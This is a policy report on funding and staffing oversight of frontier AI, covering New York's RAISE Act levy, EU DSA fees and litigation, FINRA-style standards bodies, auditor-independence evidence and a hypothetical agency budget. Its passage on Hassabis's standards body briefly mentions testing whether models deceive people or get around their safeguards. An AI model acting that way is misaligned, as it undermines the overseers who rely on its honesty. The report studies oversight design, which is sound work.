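A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and people the office can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if its ownership changes.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes other duties that continue after filing. Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone.

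The office can write rules, including rules that require further reports, and can share what it receives with other agencies. From 2028, it must report each year to the governor and legislature. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement or pay its share, and recover the unpaid amount. A year of those fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that owes the levy. If a large developer fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

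The RAISE Act requires disclosure and reporting but does not license models. According to PolicyRisk, large developers cannot run a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure and a paid assessment. Although these conditions resemble a license, a developer meets them by filing a form and paying the assessment. The office does not review the model first or decide whether the company may release it.

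Which costs the levy covers is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as a share of the office's operating expenses. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes it more narrowly, as covering the cost of administering the disclosure obligations. Under the broader description, developers would pay for the specialists who study their risk assessments. Under the narrower one, they might pay for little more than a system for receiving disclosures, and the state would have to fund the rest.

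DFS does not appear to have announced a budget, a hiring plan or a fee rule for the office. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (May 2026) noted that the office still had no name and advised companies to watch for new rules. The act may also face a federal challenge, because President Trump's December 2025 executive order directs agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome. This risk could make recruitment harder, since the office would lose its levy if a court struck down the act.

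### Six developers and a $10 million bill

Both law firms describe each company's share as "pro rata", but neither explains what the share is proportional to. The choice of measure makes a large difference when few companies pay.

Suppose the office costs $10 million a year, enough for about 28 senior technical staff at the $350,000 each that IFP estimated for CAISI, and six imaginary developers share the bill. A and B are technology conglomerates with total revenue of $400 billion and $200 billion, of which AI brings in $25 billion and $10 billion. C, D and F sell only AI and take in $50 billion, $30 billion and $5 billion. E takes in $15 billion, including $5 billion from AI. Their payments, in millions of dollars, would be:

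| Developer | Equal shares | By total revenue | By AI revenue | By total revenue, with no share above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 5.71 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| B | 1.67 | 2.86 | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| C | 1.67 | 0.71 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| D | 1.67 | 0.43 | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| E | 1.67 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| F | 1.67 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Largest payer's share | 17% | 57% | 40% | 25% |

Equal shares are the hardest to dispute and make the regulator least dependent on its largest payers. But a developer that had just passed the $500 million threshold would pay about 0.3% of its revenue, while A would pay 0.0004%.

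Splitting the bill in proportion to total revenue fixes that unfairness but makes the office depend on A for more than half its income. If A left New York, everyone else's bill would more than double. AI revenue is closer to what the office oversees, but it is much harder to measure. A could argue for years about how much of its advertising revenue comes from a chatbot built into its search engine.

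In the last column, a cap limits concentration directly by holding each company to 25% of the total. The cap cuts A's payment to $2.5 million, and the other five companies divide the remaining $7.5 million by revenue. That would raise B's bill to $5 million, so the cap applies to B as well, and the four smaller companies divide the remaining $5 million. C then pays exactly 25%. The office depends less on A, but D, E and F each pay about three and a half times what they would without the cap.

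All these sums are tiny for the companies. Relying on a few payers is also less risky here than it was at the Office of Thrift Supervision, which could lose a bank's fees if the bank switched to another regulator. A developer can escape New York's levy only by giving up the New York market or falling below the threshold. The fee formula still matters because companies can dispute it, as they have in the EU.

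### How the EU charges online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and it places the strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these services itself. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* counts 28 such services after the Commission added three on August 31, 2026. ChatGPT, which had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, became the first AI chatbot on the list, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

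Companies on the list must pay an annual supervisory fee (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will probably owe its first fee in 2027, because a listing takes effect four months after the Commission notifies the company. The fee pays for supervision under the DSA, not for the AI Office's work under the AI Act.

The method comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023). Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year, including staff, computer systems and outside experts, and corrects for past surpluses or shortfalls. It then divides the total according to how many people use each service and how many days of the year the service was on the list. In simplified form:

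basic amount = total cost × (service's monthly users × days on the list) ÷ (the same product, added up for all services)

No company pays more than 0.05% of its corporate group's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. If the group made €1 billion, the company pays at most €500,000, and if the group made a loss, the company pays nothing. The Commission divides any amount above these limits among the companies still below theirs, and repeats the process until it has allocated the whole cost.

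If three platforms with 200 million, 200 million and 100 million users shared a cost of €50 million, they would owe €20 million, €20 million and €10 million. If the first made a loss, it would pay nothing, and the second and third would owe about €33 million and €17 million, provided their profits were high enough.

This limit is based on profit, which reflects what a company can afford rather than how much supervision it needs. Under it, OpenAI will owe nothing for ChatGPT in any year that follows a loss. An AI developer can grow very large while losing money, so a similar limit on an AI levy could exempt some of the companies that most need supervision.

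The European Commission charged the largest online platforms €58.2 million for supervision in 2025, up from €45 million for 2024 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision*). The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the actual cost for 2025 lower, at €42.6 million, partly because the Commission hired staff later than planned. The Commission will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. The fee funded the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff, almost twice the 71 people in the two units that enforce the AI Act.

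### What Meta and TikTok won

The Commission needed comparable user numbers to set the first fees in November 2023, but companies had counted their users in different ways, and some wanted to keep information about their counts confidential. So the Commission made its own estimates using data from the analytics companies Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached a description of the method to each company's fee decision. Meta and TikTok each sued the Commission.

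On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for both companies. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use one method for everyone and rely on outside data. It annulled the decisions because the Commission had not set out the detailed fee method in a delegated act, a general regulation, as the DSA requires. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission has to consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament or national governments can object before it takes effect.

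The 2023 regulation listed possible sources for the user numbers, including "any other information available to the Commission", but did not explain how to calculate them. The judges considered the user count an essential part of the fee. They ruled that the Commission could not attach the method to individual fee decisions and so avoid the scrutiny that a delegated act receives. The Commission argued that it would have to update a very detailed regulation every year as estimation methods changed, but the judges said it had not shown that its method was too detailed to include.

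Neither company got an immediate refund. The judges had found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay, and they worried that refunds would leave the Commission without enough money for supervision. They kept the annulled decisions in force until the Commission could replace them, for up to 12 months after the judgments become final.

The Commission said the court had confirmed that its method was sound, and its spokesperson called the ruling "a purely formal correction on the procedure", according to bbc.bm. The claim about the method goes too far, because the judges upheld part of the first of TikTok's five main objections and then left the others undecided.

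It is unclear whether the Commission has replaced the method. *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change* (Newman, 2025) reports that in May 2025, before the judgments, the Commission promised to propose a change to the fee rule by the end of June. After losing, it appealed both judgments to the EU's highest court, and the 12-month deadline will not start until the judgments become final. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* dates the appeal in Meta's case to November 20, 2025. Six days later the Commission issued a new fee decision for TikTok, and TikTok sued again. The Commission's March 2026 report still cites the 2023 regulation and mentions no new way of counting users.

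By then eleven cases were pending, two over the 2023 fees, three over the 2024 fees and six over the 2025 fees. Google, Amazon, the fashion retailer Zalando and the porn site Stripchat had joined Meta and TikTok. The newest cases also challenge the use of profits from the whole corporate group, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). All the companies still paid their 2025 fees on time.

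### Writing a formula that can survive a lawsuit

A levy collects a fixed total, so reducing one company's share raises the others'. Almost any formula therefore gives some company a reason to sue, and large technology companies can easily afford to. The Commission lost its case over a figure that its regulation required but did not explain how to calculate.

If New York has nothing more specific than "pro rata", it is in a weaker position than the Commission was. New York's courts won't apply EU law, but companies could still argue that DFS had invented a method without proper authority. DFS can reduce that risk by using its rulemaking power to set the method before it sends the first bills. The rule would need to specify the measure, such as revenue, and the year it is taken from. It would also need to specify whether affiliates count towards a company's share as well as towards the threshold,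 and who covers the shortfall if a developer leaves partway through the year.

A formula based on past revenue also needs a rule for companies that have none. A draft EU regulation described by A&O Shearman set a flat fee of €400,000 a year for new providers of combined market data until they had enough turnover data. New York avoids this problem by charging only companies that already have $500 million in revenue. A levy on anyone who trained a sufficiently large model would need such a rule, since a new developer may train one before selling anything.

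The Commission's worry about constant updates is reasonable, particularly for AI, where companies' products and sources of income change quickly. A legislature could put the main measure and any limits in the statute and leave the detailed calculations to a regulation, which is easier to amend. But the agency would have to publish the calculation before using it, even if that meant revising the regulation every year.

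The statute should also protect the agency's income while companies dispute their bills. The Commission collects its fees a year in advance, and the General Court kept the fee decisions in force after annulling them, so the supervisors kept their funding. An AI agency could not count on a court to do the same, so its statute could require companies to pay while they appeal and give the agency time to reissue a faulty bill. Otherwise, an agency that relied on six developers for all its income might have to refund a full year's budget after losing one case over the formula.

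## Private bodies paid by AI developers

New York and the European Union both bill technology companies through a government office. Several plans that gained support in 2026 would instead have AI developers pay a private organization to check their models. Some would have the industry fund a single body for all developers, while others would have each developer hire its own checker, as companies hire accountants. A private body could pay staff more than a government office and might start work sooner, but its income would come from the companies it has to judge.

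### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026), Demis Hassabis called on the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so his own company would help pay for the body and submit models to it. He wrote that the body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract top specialists and pay for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, based on an interview with him, adds that the board would also include industry and government representatives, with independent members in the majority.

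The body would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. Developers would share these models with it for review up to 30 days before release. Its testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests.

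Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. That second stage would be licensing, although Hassabis doesn't use the word. He wrote that it could follow quickly but didn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said he understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory system.

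Developers would also help write the first tests, which they would pay for and could decline to take. Hassabis wants the body eventually to build its own held-out tests, which developers can't see in advance and so can't train their models to pass.

The 30-day limit matches the voluntary testing window in President Trump's June executive order. His adviser David Sacks secured that window in place of a longer one in an earlier plan, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Hassabis doesn't say what happens if reviewers need more time. If a mandatory review ended in automatic approval after 30 days, reviewers would face the same kind of pressure as drug reviewers near a deadline, with far less time to resolve a hard case. If the model couldn't be released until the review was finished, the body would have much more power, and developers might be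 less eager to fund it.

### How FINRA works

Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, funded by its industry but supervised by a government agency. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to join, and its more than 3,000 members pay fees based on factors such as revenue, number of brokers and trading volume. FINRA writes rules for its members and examines whether they follow them. It can fine or expel a firm, and few brokerages could stay in business after expulsion.

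The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms it has punished. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, Congress gave the SEC more power in 1975 to change the rules of self-regulatory bodies and enforce the law directly, after experience with FINRA's predecessor and other such bodies had exposed gaps. An AI body might follow the same path, with federal officials eventually making many decisions that its founders had meant to leave to technical experts.

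FINRA's board has more public members than industry members. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that this protects the board less than it seems to. Public members can develop their own conflicts of interest, so the board's priorities can drift even if the balance of seats stays the same.

Critics say FINRA is too easy on the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Kahn also describes an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases. SLCG found that FINRA gave no firm its new "restricted" label for high-risk brokerages in the first year it could, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. This evidence is limited because it covers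 only one year, and SLCG's clients may benefit from criticism of FINRA.

### Where the comparison with brokers fails

The largest difference from FINRA is the number of payers. FINRA can expel a small brokerage with little effect on its revenue. A body for frontier AI might have only six members, and any of them could leave while participation was voluntary. If one left, the body would lose both that company's fees and access to its models.

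FINRA's examiners also have an easier technical job because they can compare a broker's records with a written rule, for example on how much capital the firm must hold. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of frontier AI testing. Testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model.

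The test results may be dangerous too. Tests of a model's hacking ability could quickly produce a national security secret, which a FINRA examination has never done, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be an obvious target for spies.

The SEC's authority over FINRA comes from securities law, and an AI model isn't a security. The administration could encourage developers to form a private body, but it would probably need Congress to give that body power to keep models off the market. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors free markets, has raised constitutional objections to the idea. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarizes a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier on whether the idea could survive such objections.

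In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokerages, from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private organization can't put a firm out of business without government review. If a private AI body refused to approve a model, a government agency might therefore have to review the refusal promptly, and the agency would need its own experts to do that well.

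### The Treasury plan and the White House accord

The idea was circulating before Hassabis wrote about it. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, traces it from his own proposal in April to the "FARO" plan that Google published in June. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, which White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing.

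*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Claims Journal's republication of the Bloomberg article, describes an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry. The SEC would oversee it and companies would fund it. According to a summary of the report by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the administration had not settled the funding details, which tests the body would run or exactly what the SEC would do. The plan may have changed later, as Gadinis (2026) wrote in September, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, that the body would report to a Treasury official.

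In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization had circulated inside the government in the preceding weeks, but that the effort had stalled. On September 14, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A developer should monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

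Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it leaves room for later laws and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The accord gives the companies some of the work that Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority to do. It doesn't appear to specify who chooses or pays the outside auditor, so each developer will presumably choose and pay its own.

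### Speed, pay and expertise

Supporters of a private body mainly argue that government is too slow and pays too little. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that a private organization could update its tests without a federal rulemaking, pay market salaries, and collect assessments from its members instead of waiting for Congress to appropriate money. Hassabis thought such a body could open within months, ideally before the end of 2026.

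The pay argument is strong because salaries at CAISI, the federal testing office, are far below what developers pay. Frazier argues more broadly that existing government systems can't reliably detect the risks of advanced models or judge whether developers have dealt with them. Congress can address the pay gap without industry money, though, by exempting a public agency from ordinary pay limits.

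A common body could also help developers do things that none of them wants to do alone. An essay in Lawfare describes AI risk as a collective action problem, in which a company that takes more care may fall behind its rivals. Hassabis goes further than most in suggesting that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. A slowdown only works if every leading developer takes part, which is another reason a long voluntary stage would be risky.

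The proposal attracted unusual agreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, while Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Sacks, who has generally opposed regulation of technology companies, thought it better than direct government control. Their support makes the plan more feasible, but most of these people run companies that the body might oversee, so their approval is poor evidence of how strict the body would be.

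### Objections and remedies

Nguyen and colleagues think a body inspired by FINRA could be reasonable if its designers settle the hard questions first. Their main worry is independence, and they compare a developer-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose splitting the work into three parts and funding each one differently:

| Work | Who would do or pay for it |
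|---|---|
| Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean | Funders outside the AI industry only |
| Building shared testing tools | Developers, through an engineering body such as MLCommons |
| Evaluating the models | Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as RAND paired with a civil rights group |

This would let developers pay for expensive equipment without funding the work of defining safety. Nguyen and colleagues don't name a source for the neutral money. It would have to come from taxpayers, foundations or perhaps allied governments, which might find it easier to fund a small standards group than a whole testing agency.

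They also want to tie funding to access. A developer would sign a multi-year agreement to pay and to provide access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either commitment after an unwelcome finding. Companies now choose whether to grant access, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time.

Nguyen and colleagues also propose remedies for secrecy, staffing and the limits of testing. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and only people with clearance would see the most dangerous details. Scholarships in exchange for service would bring in new evaluators, and conflict-of-interest rules would discourage them from using the job to get hired by a developer. The body would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model, and would state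 that its early results were provisional. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, since other countries may not trust a body that American companies pay for.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the Roosevelt Institute, is more skeptical. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight. He proposes putting any private body inside a wider system that elected governments control. Washington Mutual is a warning to both sides of this debate, because the bank's supervisor, a public agency with full legal powers, still deferred to its largest payer.

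### The accounting alternative

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks both a new agency and the Treasury's version would leave the final decision to an official whom the president can fire. He would have private auditors do the inspections and an independent board write the standard they apply. He argues that developers already publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, but nobody independent checks that they followed their own procedures.

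His model is the international board that writes accounting standards. The accounting profession set up the board's predecessor in London in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognize the predecessor's rules until that body changed. In 2001, the board became separate from the industry that paid for it. Members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms, and received salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009, a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could join the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

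This history shows that a private club can become more independent when a powerful regulator refuses to accept its work. But the change took 28 years, and the club wanted the SEC's acceptance. An AI standards board would need a similar incentive, such as a law that accepts only audits done under its rules.

The source of the money also matters. Since 2002, the American accounting board, which Gadinis describes as having the same design, has drawn much of its income from a compulsory fee on public companies. Because the fee is compulsory, a company can't stop paying when it dislikes a new standard.

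Good standards also didn't stop companies from influencing the auditors who applied them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a separate board to inspect the auditors. Gadinis's plan would need similar safeguards, because applying an AI safety standard would take at least as much judgment as applying an accounting standard.

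### Licensed verifiers in California

In September 2026, California acted before the federal government by enacting SB 813, on independent organizations that verify AI models, and AB 1405, on people who audit AI systems. Gadinis welcomed the state's registration of "the inspectors" but asked what standard they would inspect against, since nobody had written a common one.

The original 2025 version of SB 813 closely resembled a plan that the policy writer Dean Ball published that year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under Ball's plan, a government body would license several private certifiers. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that sought it would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government would supervise the certifiers and could revoke a negligent certifier's license.

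State Senator Jerry McNerney's original bill would have had California's attorney general approve the private organizations. Each would have submitted a plan for judging whether a developer had reduced serious risks to an acceptable level. The attorney general would also have written conflict-of-interest rules, including disclosure of each organization's board members and funders. Legislators later amended the bill, so the enacted terms may differ.

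AB 1405 began as a proposal to register AI auditors. Its 2025 version would require anyone performing an AI audit mandated by state law to first enroll with a state agency and pay a fee. The agency would publish a list of enrolled auditors and accept reports of misconduct. The bill also restricted some ties between auditors and the companies they audit. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but the fee would fund the register, not the audits, so the audited company would normally still pay its auditor.

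Competition among certifiers could make Ball's system better or worse. A developer might choose the certifier with the best engineers, or the one most likely to approve its model. With perhaps six large customers in the market, a certifier that refused one of them could lose a big part of its income. The threat of revocation discourages leniency, but only if state officials can recognize a lenient certificate before the model causes harm. The state would need technical staff to do this, though fewer than it would need to test every model.

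Ball's incentive may also be hard to offer nationally. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers...*, reports that Bessent said in September that the government would not shield AI companies from liability. Without some legal protection, a developer would have less reason to submit voluntarily to a strict certifier.

### METR's independence and its limits

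METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, relies on donations. It says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. Even without charging developers, it can get substantial access. According to Gadinis, four developers gave it a month with their unreleased models in the spring of 2026.

But METR has no legal right to that access, and the terms can limit what it publishes. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because it drew on confidential information.

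Outsiders can't easily tell whether a review like that changed anything important. An agency with a legal right to the same information could read all of it and decide for itself what had to stay confidential.

Donations are a limited way to fund a whole licensing system, because donors can change their priorities and some may have views about how strict AI regulation should be.

### What happened to credit ratings

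Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid the main American agencies for their ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. An issuer could then hire whichever agency rated its bonds highest.

The Senate subcommittee that investigated Washington Mutual also examined these agencies. It reported that more than 90% of the top ratings given to securities backed by subprime mortgages from 2006 and 2007 later fell to "junk", the grade for risky debt. The payment system contributed, but the agencies' models also relied on too little experience with the new kinds of mortgage, and few people expected house prices to fall nationwide.

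Standard & Poor's (S&P) offers better evidence about the effect of payment itself, because it charged investors until 1974 and then began charging issuers. Moody's was already charging issuers in the early 1970s. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came only in bonds where S&P had more to gain, such as those likely to bring higher fees.

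Using Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark makes it harder to attribute the change to the economy or to safer borrowers, though this wasn't a randomized experiment and higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. The incentive then became more dangerous with mortgage securities because of two conditions that also apply to frontier AI. A few large banks brought much of the business, and the product was too new for anyone to check the ratings against a long record.

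### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct test of a remedy comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new audit system and left the others under the old one:

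| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed fee that covered a proper audit |
| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor's pay | Engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for more accurate auditors in the second year |

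Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, fine particles that harm the lungs. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors adjusted or invented them. Plants often paid auditors less than an honest audit would have cost.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The same auditors also reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so better incentives could change the behavior of auditors who had previously hidden violations. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest average effect that came mostly from the dirtiest plants.

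The trial combined random assignment, central payment and rechecks, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. It does show that private auditors can report honestly on the companies that fund the system, provided those companies don't choose them or set their pay. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random.

An AI agency could copy much of this. Developers would pay into a pool under a fixed formula, the agency would pick an evaluator for each model from an approved list, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. But there would be far fewer evaluations. If six developers each released two frontier models a year, rechecking 20% of the evaluations would mean repeating two or three a year. A lenient evaluator could go undetected for years, so the agency would have to repeat part of nearly every evaluation.

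Rechecks would also be harder to interpret than repeat measurements of a smokestack, because two good teams can get different results from the same model if one builds better scaffolding. The agency would need the full records of each test to tell poor work from a legitimate difference in method. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the chosen evaluator had to negotiate access with the developer, whereas in Gujarat the law required every plant on the list to submit to an audit.

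## Cost, staff and funding of a public AI licensing agency

A system of randomly assigned private evaluators would still need a public agency to choose the evaluators, repeat some of their tests and make developers cooperate. Several American proposals would go further and let a federal agency keep a dangerous model off the market. These proposals describe the agency's powers in some detail but include very little about how many people it would need or who would pay them.

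### What the proposals say about money and staff

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants an aviation-style regulator for AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he wants it to be able to block a model's release "from Day 1". The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June is more tentative. In it, Anthropic says governments should "ultimately" be able to block releases, sets out several ways to arrange this, and accepts that governments might start with something lighter.

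The framework covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The agency could fine them, stop further releases until they fix a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One optional safeguard would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an outside evaluator's finding of significant risk, rather than on its own assessment. The agency would then need fewer experts, but it could not act if its staff noticed a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

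Anthropic suggests paying the outside evaluators with government money or a common industry fund, but gives no budget, fee or staff number for the agency itself. The comparison with aviation doesn't show how to fund the agency, because aviation taxes largely fund the FAA and Congress has created no similar tax on AI use.

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models, though developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, which will largely determine how many experts the government has to employ. Negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm,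 according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so there was no budget to examine. The talks were at a standstill at the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, is the most explicit about fees. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an independent agency that could charge the companies it regulates, "similar to the FDA's proven approach". ControlAI argues that fees would align incentives and ensure prompt action. The FDA's experience supports the claim about prompt action better than the one about incentives, since its fees paid for faster reviews but also gave the industry a say in the deadlines. ControlAI doesn't estimate the size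 of the fees or the staff.

The agency would need a large staff because ControlAI wants three kinds of license. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and another to build an application on a licensed model. Data centers capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would also need one. About a hundred of the leading AI chips of 2023 can reach that speed, so the agency would have to license a great many data centers as well as a few developers. Automatically approving applications that closely resemble earlier ones would reduce the work somewhat.

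Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would create a cabinet-level department to enforce a ban on superintelligence and monitor frontier models. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions an expert advisory board but gives no budget or staff numbers. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the department had working rules and review processes. Developers would therefore have equally strong reasons to want the department funded quickly and to press for it to be declared ready too soon.

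The House's FRONTIER Act would take a smaller step, creating an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license private verifiers and receive incident reports. The LessWrong post *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for establishing this office in a single line of its definitions while assigning it a long list of duties. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The NRC took an average of 137 days to hire one person in 2024, so a new office using ordinary federal hiring procedures could spend most of the 180 days recruiting people to write the rules.

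The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for voluntary standards and guidelines rather than licensing, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Researchers have said more about staffing than legislators have. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and concluded that auditing advanced AI could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, as auditing in nuclear safety and the life sciences does. They want public staff to carry out the safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model. Private firms, under public oversight, could do security audits, governance audits and tests that need only the access a customer has. Their staffing estimate is based on other industries rather than a count of the tasks involved, so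 it is best used as a rough check on a budget built from those tasks.

### A hypothetical budget

The budget below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes six developers, near the bottom of the five to ten American frontier firms given in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The agency must approve each frontier model before release.

| | Low case | High case |
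|---|---|---|
| Models reviewed a year | 12 | 24 |
| Staff hours per review | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Reviewers, at 1,500 productive hours each | 80 | 400 |
| Other staff (standards, new tests, inspections, legal work) | 40 | 200 |
| Cost per person, with benefits and overhead | $350,000 | $600,000 |
| Total staff cost | $42 million | $360 million |
| Computing | $3 million | $90 million |
| Security | $5 million | $50 million |
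| **Total per year** | **$50 million** | **$500 million** |

The number of hours is the most important guess. For comparison, OTS spent about 31,000 hours on one examination of Washington Mutual, and the NRC's $30.1 million fee cap for a new reactor would pay for about 89,000 hours at its full hourly rate. The figure for productive hours is close to the NRC's. The lower cost per person is IFP's estimate for senior technical staff at CAISI, and the higher cost would allow salaries well above the ordinary federal scale.

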